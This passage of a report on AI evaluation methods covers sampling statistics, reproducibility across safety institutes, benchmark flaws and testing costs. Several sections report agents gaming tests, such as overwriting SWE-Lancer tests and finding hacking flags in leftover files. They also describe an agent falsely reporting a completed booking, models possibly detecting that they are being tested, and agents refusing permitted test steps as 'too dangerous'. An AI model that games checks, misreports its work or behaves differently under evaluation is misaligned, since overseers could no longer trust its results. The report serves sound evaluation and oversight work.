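Another 45 questions like these would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much the score would typically vary. For a share p of n questions, it is the square root of p × (1 − p) ÷ n. For a score of 60% on 45 questions, that is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 45, or about 7.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 46% to 74%. So the model may be comfortably above the line or a little below it, and this test isn't enough to determine which.

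The table shows how the interval shrinks with more questions if the score stays at 60%.

| Questions in the evaluation set | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 7.3 | 46–74% |
| 93 | 5.1 | 50–70% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 53–67% |
| 369 | 2.6 | 55–65% |

If she could use all 200 questions for evaluation, the same score would clear the threshold. A margin of error of 5 points either way takes about 369 questions, more than the benchmark has. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the margin takes four times as many.

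She could have worked this out before running anything. The Network recommends power analysis, calculating beforehand how likely a test of a given size is to detect a real difference. With 45 questions, the model must get at least 29 right for the bottom of the interval to be above 50%. A model whose true rate is 60% would do that only about a third of the time. With 200 questions, it would get a high enough score about five times in six.

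Repeating questions reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the model's replies, but not the uncertainty from which questions are in the set. If the engineer asked each of the 45 questions five times and treated the 225 answers as answers to 225 different questions, the interval would wrongly narrow to about 54% to 66%, and the model would seem to pass. If the model always gets the same 27 questions right, the repeats add no information about how it would do on other questions.

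NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar questions outside the benchmark. The inspectorate needs the second figure because care homes won't be asking about these 45 stories. NIST's researchers recommend a more complex statistical model, which they tested on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. In many cases it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than the usual methods, but using it requires a statistician or someone willing to spend about two weeks learning the statistics.

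The 70–80% rule makes things worse for anyone with a small benchmark, although the Network says in a footnote that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. If 150 questions are enough for tuning, a benchmark of 524 would leave her 369 for evaluation. Under the percentages, she would need a benchmark of 1,230 to 1,845 questions to have that many left. With her 200 questions, she could tune on about 100 and keep 93 for evaluation, just enough for a score of 60% to reach the line. The prompt might be slightly worse, which seems a good trade for a yes-or-no decision, but she has to choose the split before she sees the score.

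### From code to transcripts

The next steps are ordinary software work, and published tools do most of it. The Network asks evaluators to number each version of the test, keep its parts separate (as Inspect does), and document its known limitations. The engineer mainly has to record which version she used.

She then runs a few questions to check that everything works before paying for the whole set, and alternates small runs with larger ones until she trusts the setup. The Network suggests using the exploratory questions to compare her results with the developer's published scores, but there are at most five of them. That is enough to detect a broken connection, but too few to reliably distinguish a model that scores 80% from one that has slipped to 65%. The 150 tuning questions would be a better check, as long as she runs them once with the developer's settings before changing anything.

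During the full run, the evaluator keeps complete logs, including the grading model's reasoning if another model marks the answers. She also records the model version, the provider, the exact code and every setting, and labels each run as a trial or a final result. If the model's vendor disputes the finding a year later, an average score will be hard to defend without these records.

Some problems don't show up in the average. A model with internet access may look up the answers. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers internet access an especially consequential choice for this reason. A model may also behave differently because something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can report cases where a model's reasoning mentions this, but the Network warns that a model may detect a test without its reasoning mentioning it, and measuring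 that remains an open research problem.

So someone has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model received and wrote. The Network recommends paying particular attention to failures and oddities and sorting them into types. Software can scan a large set for refusals or signs of cheating, but a person needs to check a sample of its findings. The engineer has only 18 wrong answers and can read them all in an afternoon.

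She finds that in four of them the model refused to answer, apparently because the story mentioned a resident's sedatives. If she drops those four questions, the score becomes 27 out of 41, or 66%, with an interval from about 51% to 80%, and the model passes. If she counts them as failures, the result stays undecided. Whether nurses across the country have to confirm their notes therefore depends on how she treats the four refusals.

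The published material doesn't settle how she should count refusals. The Network says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals and recommends examining the logs. METR's approach of correcting for spurious failures suits a test of what a model could do in the wrong hands, since a determined user would find a way round the refusal. But a night nurse in a care home who gets a refusal still doesn't know about the sedatives. Refusals should therefore count as failures here, and that rule should have been set before anyone knew how many there were. One way to ensure this is preregistration, which the Network's glossary describes as agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before starting work on the model. The draft can include a line on refusals, with a blank for the number.

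### The infrastructure around the test

The engineer has managed all this with a laptop and a paid account. An evaluator who wants to test agents, or to run large tests every month, needs much more. Much of that supporting work is rarely documented, according to UK AISI, and its Engineering Playbook of June 2026 shares the methods it developed over two years of building. The Playbook divides the work into five layers:

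1. **Evaluate** is the testing software, with Inspect at its centre.
2. **Isolate** keeps a tested model away from anything it could damage, with stronger containment for riskier work. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.
3. **Connect** sits between the researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the organisation can see who used what and control the cost.
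4. **Run** provides the researcher's working environment: a machine, data, computing power and a way to turn a finished tool into an application.
5. **Scale** provides enough computing power to host the largest models whose weights are public.

Teams can adopt one layer without the others. For 200 written questions, the care inspectorate needs Evaluate and perhaps a simple form of Connect, if only to track spending. The AI Office, which may have to test whether a model can break into computers, would need at least Isolate as well. A larger test also requires choices about computing budgets, and AISI has found that raising an agent's budget cap changes its measured capability.

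UK AISI hopes that organisations will use the Playbook as a plan for "building their own AISI". So far, the evidence that others can reuse its tools comes mostly from specialists. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. AISI reports that it helped both organisations, as well as CAISI, to adopt its sandboxing tools. These teams received help even though they already had specialist engineers. An inspectorate with one engineer would probably need more help, and a written guide can't answer follow-up questions.

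The Playbook links to code where UK AISI has released it, and AISI describes the release as a snapshot that it will keep updating. Users will have to keep up with the changes, which is a burden for an office whose only engineer may leave.

### What the instructions leave out

The Network left out building tests, interpreting results, safeguards, agents and uplift. It also left out tests that need experts to judge professional work and tests of what a model tends to do. That scope is reasonable for a beginner, and the Network recommends other guides, including METR's protocol for agents and a RAND paper on uplift studies. Its members plan to work on agents next.

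Regulators of the most powerful models need the missing parts most. Of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, cyber offence depends largely on what an agent can do with tools over many steps. Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. For biological and chemical weapons, an uplift study is the most direct test of whether the model helps a person do something they couldn't have done with a search engine. The only way to check a company's claim that its safeguards work is to try to get past them. An automated quiz is at best a first screen for any of these.

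AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports the Network's discussions up to February 2026. The members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but they haven't settled how. This is another gap for the inspectorate, because care homes buy an assistant with its own instructions and checks, and the engineer tested only the model inside it.

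A newer publication covers only one of the omitted steps, building a test. In August 2026 NIST released a draft, AI 200-2, that gives organisations a four-stage method for making their own evaluations. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), an organisation puts a system through a set of events, each of which yields data on a concept the organisation wants to measure. The inspectorate could use this method to build a test from real handover notes, though someone would still have to write the notes and mark the answers.

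The closest counterpart to the Network's document is NIST's AI 800-2, the January 2026 draft on which the members built. Its first two parts, on choosing benchmarks and running them, cover the same topics, though it calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The similarity isn't independent confirmation that the advice is right, because CAISI wrote the NIST draft and belongs to the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the members' early consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts.

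On reporting, the Network only briefly advises stating the uncertainty. The third part of the NIST draft recommends that evaluators report results for each question as well as in total and qualify their claims, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. To avoid misleading an inspector, the engineer could write that this version of the model got 60% of 45 plain-English questions right, with a 95% interval of 46% to 74%, and that the test didn't cover abbreviations or any particular product.

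The managers had agreed to act if the model couldn't get half the questions right, but they hadn't said what to do if the test left that in doubt. They could require nurses to confirm the notes now, because the model hasn't clearly passed, or wait until it has clearly failed. The choice depends on how bad a missed dose is compared with losing a few minutes of a nurse's time on every shift, and on what the law allows the inspectorate to order. Better statistics can narrow the range of inconclusive scores, but the managers still have to decide what to do when a score falls within it.

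### When there isn't time for everything

Following every recommendation would take an evaluator weeks, and many have only days. The Network has not settled which recommendations should come first, or whether a less resource-intensive version of a test is good practice. Its members had already raised the question of priorities in February, including how much elicitation to do. According to AISI, they agreed then that evaluators with limited resources should still check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.

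The most practical advice so far comes from France's evaluation institute. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators should begin with light testing to see whether anything warrants a closer look, and state the limits of what they did. For the engineer, that could mean running 20 of the tuning questions with a plain prompt and reading every reply. If the model gets 19 right, its score is well above half, even allowing for the small sample, and she can move on to checking the products themselves. If it gets 11 right, she learns on the first afternoon that 45 questions probably won't settle the matter and that she should look for a larger benchmark. If it gets only three right, she can't yet conclude that the model is bad at the task, because a better prompt might raise its score.

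## Whether two teams following the same method get the same result

The engineer's 60% is one team's result. If a second inspectorate followed the same guidance on the same model and got 48%, the vendor would quote the higher figure and its critics the lower one. The International Network has run three joint exercises relevant to this problem, and Korea and Singapore later ran a test between themselves. The teams were state institutes with specialist staff who could call each other, so an office working alone would probably have more trouble matching another team's result.

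### Three institutes and a maths test

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports tests that the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each ran in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Teams should agree on GSM8K, one of the benchmarks, about as easily as on any benchmark, because it consists of grade-school maths problems with numerical answers. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples first, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the model scored 89.9% in the Singaporean test, 94.8% in the British test and 96.4% in the American test.

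The teams met weekly, swapped code and logs, and read the transcripts together. They found two causes, neither related to arithmetic. One was output parsing, the step in which software picks the final answer out of a longer reply. If a model ends with "she earns $18 from the 9 eggs", a program that takes the last number will record 9 instead of 18. The other was the limit on reply length, which can cut a model off before it reaches its answer. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

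The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The British team scored 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7 on a scale that combines precision and recall. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans asked it to reason first and spent extra time refining more prescriptive instructions. This time the gap came from different amounts of work on elicitation, not from a mistake, so debugging couldn't close it. The teams instead reported the whole spread of scores and the choices behind each one.

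### Languages and agents

In its second exercise, in February 2025, the Network tried to remove such differences in advance. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes tests of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK. Singapore ran the safety questions in all ten languages. For the cybersecurity tests, members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used Inspect, which shortened the review. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese questions on their own systems to check whether the computing environment changed the scores, but the Network did not quantify the effect in its summary.

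The main disagreement was now over grading. A model graded the replies, and its scores looked fairly similar across languages. But native speakers found errors in the grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The human reviewers' guides were detailed but still left room for interpretation, even within a single language.

Marking was harder when the models being tested were agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the third exercise, which the Network first published in July 2025. Eight countries and the European Commission took part. In one half, led by Singapore, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in each of nine languages. Two other models judged what the agents did, as did people from the institutes. Depending on the language,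 one judge model's verdicts differed from the humans' on 15–36% of tasks and the other's on 23–41%.

The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judges classed the request as harmless. In other tasks, an agent began a harmful job and then stopped to ask a question, which human annotators counted as a failure and some judges counted as a pass. The human annotators found that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. A regulator relying only on the judges would have had results with an error about as large as the difference between the two agents.

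In the other half, the UK's AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two downloadable models, labelled E and F, on hacking puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The AI Office is now a regulator with enforcement powers, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the office ran the tests itself. All three teams first ran a common baseline, and then each changed different settings. The exercise therefore provides more evidence about which settings matter than about how far teams' results differ.

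Most settings made little difference. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. Changing the temperature lowered Model E's scores but hardly affected Model F's. The report's list of key findings mistakenly names F as the sensitive model, so an evaluator who read only that list would take extra care with the wrong model.

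Luck had a larger effect on the results. The teams gave each model ten attempts at each of the 79 puzzles in a benchmark called Intercode. Model E had mixed results on 49% of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and Model F had mixed results on 57%. Two teams that gave the same model one attempt at each puzzle could disagree on a large share of them, even if they followed the same method.

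### Twelve scenarios, tested twice

The most direct evidence comes from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026). The Korean and Singaporean institutes each contributed six office scenarios. In one, an assistant must send a meeting recap to an outside company, using internal notes that discuss whether to sue that company. Both institutes ran all twelve scenarios with the same three models, ten times each, and gave the same criteria to the same judge model.

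But the institutes used different testing software, Inspect in Korea and an in-house system in Singapore. In both, a fourth model played the human user. Singapore's version took turns with the agent, while in Korea's the agent had to decide to call on it. The institutes also set different limits on how long an attempt could last, and some of Korea's tests ran on live services where Singapore used imitations.

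The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within 5 points of each other. In the sixth, they differ by 23 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide between two sets of 60 runs less than once in a hundred comparisons, so something in the software probably caused it. Baek and colleagues treated the differences between the systems as part of the design and did not isolate which difference was responsible. The gap comes almost entirely from how often Model B finished the task, since it leaked nothing in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of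 Korea's. Model B ranked first of the three models in Singapore and last in Korea on the share of runs with every part of the task correct.

Some of the smaller gaps between the two teams' scores come from how Singapore counted unfinished runs. On the Korean scenarios, Singapore left out 17 runs that hit the limit before finishing, while Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted the 17 as failures, Model A's two scores would be identical at 20.0%, and Model B's would differ by less than 2 points instead of nearly 5. Model C's gap would grow slightly, to about the same size as Model B's.

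Human checkers agreed with the judge much more often than in 2025, on 99.3% of the criteria they sampled from Singapore's runs and 95.6% from Korea's. Baek and colleagues had split each task into narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether any email contained an API key (a kind of password for software), and avoided broad ones about "sensitive information". The comparison overstates the improvement a little, because the 2025 figures count whole tasks rather than single criteria. In Singapore's sample, the judge and the human agreed on every criterion in 91.7% of runs, which is still higher than either judge's agreement rate in 2025.

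The remaining disputes were mostly about what counts as a test. One agent had to summarise a set of software issues without revealing secrets, but it read only the issue titles. The judge marked the agent as having handled the secrets safely. The human marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never seen any secrets.

The simulated user also made mistakes. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it dropped its role and offered to help the agent. In one run of the Korean flight-booking scenario, the agent couldn't find its reservation and asked the user for the details, and the user made up a confirmation number. Because of errors like these, two teams can use the same written task and still test the agent on different tasks.

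### Matching a published score

Most recipients of a published method have no partner institute to compare logs with, so they must check their results against a published score. Abbas and colleagues did this for more than 70 benchmarks in Inspect Evals. Volunteers worked in five-week groups, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers, and in pairs so that they could test each other's work. They ran leading models on each re-implemented benchmark and investigated any score outside a 5% margin of the published one. Discrepancies were often caused by the original authors not reporting the temperature or naming the provider, which may have served a compressed version of the model.

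Volunteers ran the full benchmark where they could, but because of cost they often used only a random 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would pay for. Suppose a model's published score is 60% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. On a random 100 of them, a perfect copy of the test would give a score more than 5 points from the published one about a quarter of the time, and a copy with a real error of 4 points would often pass. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets add noise and may miss rare but important cases. The maintainers also had to repeat the manual tests whenever someone updated the code.

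Running each question several times reduces the effect of chance on a model's score. Abbas and colleagues choose the number of repeats, K, using a rule from the Anthropic researcher Evan Miller. They run 100 questions ten times each, then measure how much the model's score on a single question varies between runs, averaged over the questions, and how much average scores vary from one question to another. K is large enough when the first figure divided by K is much smaller than the second.

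Suppose a model always solves a quarter of the tasks, never solves another quarter, and has an even chance on the rest, which is close to what happened on Intercode. The variance from luck and the variance from the choice of tasks are then both 0.125, so with one run per task they add equal uncertainty. With five runs per task, luck adds a fifth as much as the choice of tasks, and a sixth run would hardly help. Seah and colleagues also found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

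The rule is little help with a hard agent benchmark on which the model solves nothing, because two scores of zero match whether or not the test works. In such cases, Abbas and colleagues had contributors read the logs to make sure the agent wasn't failing because of something they could easily fix.

A second team that gets the same score may still be unable to reach the same conclusion. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of Inspect Evals, distinguishes running published code from reproducing the claim based on it. The claim also depends on choices that may be recorded only in a README file or known only to a maintainer, such as how to treat missing results like Singapore's 17 unfinished runs. The audit proposes a contract that ties a claim to the original observations and to the alternative readings its authors would accept. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common file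 format that stores a score with the context needed to interpret it. Both would help a regulator that receives results from many companies, provided the companies fill in the fields.

### When both teams are wrong

Two teams can also agree because they used the same faulty test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular agent benchmarks for two kinds of fault. In the first, an agent can pass a task without the skill it is supposed to require, or fail despite having that skill. In the second, the grader marks a wrong result as right or a right one as wrong. Seven of the ten benchmarks had the first kind of fault, and seven had the second.

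τ-bench, the customer-service test whose answer key misled the Princeton researchers, includes airline requests that are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to leave the booking alone, and the grader checks that nothing has changed. An agent that does nothing at all therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent using GPT-4o, a capable model of its time, managed 35%.

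SWE-Lancer, which tests programming, kept its test files in a password-protected archive. The password stopped an agent from reading the files but not from overwriting them, so the agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks. KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write code for graphics chips, varied the values of its test data but never their shape, and it overstated the rate of correct code by 31 percentage points.

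Other faults make models look worse. OSWorld tests agents on operating a computer, and some of its tasks use real websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browsing section, which lowered a leading agent's score there by 28 points. Two teams that ran the same code a year apart would get different scores, and the later score would be less accurate.

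The joint exercises had similar problems. One Intercode puzzle gave the wrong name for a file the agent was meant to open, encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues note that a better model could have worked around these faults, so the scores may have understated what the agents could do.

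Benchmark developers can fix such faults, so some of these figures may be out of date. Zhu and colleagues tested their checklist on CVE-Bench, a hacking test still in development. Its grader credited the agent with one type of attack if a delay command appeared anywhere in the database log, even if the command had never run. This fault alone inflated scores by 32.5 points, and the developers fixed it. A regulator that downloads an older copy of a test will still get faults that have since been fixed.

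### Cheating and the transcripts

On 21 July 2026 UK AISI, one of the best-equipped evaluators in the world, reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models had been getting credit, or trying to, by means the evaluators didn't intend.

A final score doesn't show whether an agent cheated. The grader of a hacking puzzle normally checks only whether the agent submitted the right flag, so an agent that broke the encryption and one that found the flag in a leftover file both get one point. Someone who sees only the total would credit the second agent with a skill it hadn't shown. They also wouldn't learn that it took a shortcut, which matters to a regulator worried about loss of control, since a model that ignores the point of a test may also ignore the point of an instruction. Cheating can also make teams' results differ. One team may leave in place a file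 that another removes, and teams that notice the cheating may count it as a failure, drop the run or let the score stand.

Evaluators can only find out by reading what the agent did. Researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and several universities and research groups set out a procedure for this in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator first decides what the analysis is for and organises the logs so that they can be searched, then reads some of them before writing any software to scan them.

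Teams can rarely read every transcript. In the 2025 exercise, failed attempts at the hacking puzzles averaged 133 messages in the baseline runs, against 28 for successful ones, and each model made 790 attempts on Intercode alone. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest reading some transcripts at random, along with attempts that nearly ran out of budget, which may point to a broken tool, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may point to a shortcut. Cases where a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones are also worth checking.

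In an example from their own work, a model did surprisingly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the low-scoring attempts and found that the agent was declining to take key steps because they were "too dangerous". They found a few more cases by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but manual review showed that models refuse in many other ways. A scanner that uses a language model can catch more of these refusals. The figures for environment faults in the 2025 exercise also came from a keyword search, so they may be much too high or much too low.

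Evaluators can't rely on an agent's own account of whether it completed a task. In one flight-booking task run by Baek and colleagues, an agent clicked the payment button and said it could see a message confirming payment, but its tools had shown it no such message. It then added two flights to the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete.

The evaluator needs a complete log to catch this. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends keeping the grader's input, marking scheme and decision along with the agent's work, so that later readers can also check the marking. Small details matter, as in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Researchers noticed only later that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to the model that it was being tested.

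Companies usually publish scores but not logs, so a regulator would have to ask for them. A regulator with one engineer could request the transcripts of every success on the hardest tasks and a random sample of the rest. The engineer could read a few dozen in a week and would probably learn more from them than from running the benchmark again.

### Compared with the differences that matter

A difference of around 10 points often determines whether one model is judged more capable than another, or whether a model has crossed a threshold. The regulator in the care-home example needed to tell a score of 60% from a threshold of 50%. On the virology test, o3 beat its predecessor by 9 points, and in the 2025 exercise Model E beat Model F on Intercode by about 11.

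Teams working separately can get different scores. The gap was 6 points on simple maths before debugging, 9 on reading comprehension, and 23 in the worst case between Korea and Singapore. If a rule had required an agent to complete at least half of Singapore's scenarios correctly and safely, Model B would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. Confidence intervals wouldn't have shown this risk, because they account for chance and the choice of questions but not the choice of software. Keller and colleagues observe that many reports comparing models leave out even the uncertainty that these intervals measure.

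Large differences between models are more consistent across teams. On Singapore's scenarios, both institutes found that Model B kept information safe in at least 98% of runs, while the other two models did so in about half. Model B was also the safest on Korea's scenarios in both sets of runs. A regulator could act on a gap of 40 points without worrying much about whose software was used.

For smaller gaps, a regulator has to reduce the disagreement between teams first. The maths test suggests this can work, since the American and Singaporean scores were 0.2 points apart after the teams shared code and logs. Nobody has yet shown the same for agents. Until someone does, a regulator with a borderline result would be wise to have a second team run the test on different software before it orders anything, and to write down in advance how both teams will count refusals, unfinished runs and cheating.

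## Computing cost, access to models and safe test environments

Having a second team repeat a test costs the care inspectorate very little. Its engineer sends a model 200 short questions. If each exchange takes about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers count text, the benchmark uses about 400,000 tokens and costs $2 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. An ordinary account gives her all the access she needs, and the model can't damage anything during the test because it only answers questions about sweaters.

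Regulators of the most powerful models have more difficulty running published evaluations. An agent may use millions of tokens in one attempt at a hacking task, the provider's filters may block the task for ordinary customers, and the test has to run in an environment where the agent can't harm anyone. A regulator can download the tasks and code for free, but it has to secure the computing budget, model access and safe environment itself.

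### The price of an agent test

The computing cost of a test is:

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

A test with 40 tasks and five attempts at each has 200 attempts. If the evaluator sets a token budget of 2.5 million, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, the test uses up to 500 million tokens and costs up to $2,500 at $5 per million. With a budget of 50 million tokens, the same test costs up to $50,000. These figures are illustrative and assume that every token costs the same.

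Real bills can be much lower. An agent that succeeds early usually stops early. It also reads far more than it writes, because the software sends it the full record of its work at every step. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history that takes 400 more steps reads 40 million tokens, nearly all of them repeated, and many providers charge much less for repeated text. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the testing firm Irregular reported that an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, the 200 attempts would cost $2,000. Irregular capped its own attempts at 1,000 steps and paid under $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few.

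A small office could afford that, but the formula covers only the final run. Under the International Network's split, tuning uses roughly three times as many tasks as the final run, and the office has to start again with each new model.

Evaluations also cost more as models learn to do longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. At $5 per million tokens, one attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $5,000. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has checked it only for software and hacking.

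### Why a cheap run can understate risk

Evaluators can save money by lowering the token budget. A larger budget hardly helped older models, such as those in the 2025 joint exercise. AISI and Irregular found that this began to change with models released in November 2025, which could productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allowed. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

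In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, worth about 5 points each, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. A regulator that intervenes at a 20% success rate would clear this model if it tested with 2 million tokens, but act against it if it tested with 50 million.

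A low token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most worrying. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into its simulated network, The Last Ones. No model finished the task with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also tracks a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

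The token budget also affects estimates of progress. In February 2026, AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens and estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens. An official who planned new rules around the slower trend would have less time than expected.

Extra tokens don't improve scores on every benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared scores at the token budget typical of published evaluations with scores at a much larger budget.

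| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

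The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small, but their usual token budgets are already large. AISI found that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%, so a tiny budget may not be enough. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, so a small token budget barely lowers scores.

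AISI explains that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. McFadyen and colleagues let models retry their answers up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tries added 25 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Evaluators should therefore provide this feedback when testing what a hacker could do, since a hacker finds out at once whether a password works, but not when testing medical advice, since a patient who asks about a rash gets no such feedback.

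An office can check whether its token budget was too small without paying for a second run. The logs of one run with a large budget record how many tokens each success took, so an engineer can work out what the score would have been at any lower budget. McFadyen and colleagues treat a score as nearly level if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than about 0.3 points between half the budget and the full budget. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. When a score is still rising, an evaluator can report it only as a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

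An evaluation can be useful without finding the model's ceiling. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 200 attempts at $10 each produce eight successes, each success costs $250. The figure usually falls as the token budget grows, because agents start finishing tasks, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway. A regulator can use it to estimate who could afford to use the model for the task. A cost of $250 would not deter a criminal who expects to steal $10,000. As tokens get cheaper, more criminals will be able to afford it.

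### Paying for fewer repeats

Evaluators normally decide in advance how many times to repeat each task, so they keep paying for repeats after the answer is clear. In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a free add-on to Inspect that can end a test early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool tracks the range in which the model's true score probably lies, both for each task and for the group of tasks, and stops when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise the test runs to the end. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because the test may be meant to find even a single success at something dangerous.

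AISI tried the optstop software with three kinds of scoring and three levels of model performance, and it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the conclusions. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a design of 200 questions with ten repeats each, or 2,000 runs. A saving of 97% leaves about 60 runs, too few to ask most of the questions even once. That is fine for estimating an average, but a regulator looking for a rare, serious failure may want every question asked.

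The savings would probably be smaller for an agent test. AISI used public benchmarks of mathematics, science and writing, and says a leaner design leaves less to save. The illustrative test above has only five attempts per task, and optstop doesn't reduce the computing each attempt needs. An office can still try optstop without risk, because one mode runs the full test and reports what stopping early would have saved. A separate method in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, 2026) cut computing by 80% on a leaderboard for models that process images and text, while allowing an interval 2.5 points wide.

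### The cost of testing people

In an uplift study, the main expense is paying people. Suppose that 20% of volunteers can complete a laboratory planning task with a search engine, and the evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% among volunteers who also have the model. They need about 80 people in each group. If the 160 volunteers each work for eight hours at $50 an hour, their pay comes to $64,000. To detect a rise to 30%, they need about 290 people in each group, and the pay comes to $232,000. These figures exclude laboratories, supervisors, ethical review and the experts who mark the work. A new model may also appear before the study is finished.

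Written questions are a much cheaper substitute. Under a partnership with CAISI (now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), the data company Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes, and ran it on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models answered about 67% correctly. The score measures what the models know about chemistry, not whether a novice could follow their answers in a laboratory. Scale keeps the questions private, so other offices can use the published results but can't run the test themselves.

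### Levels of access

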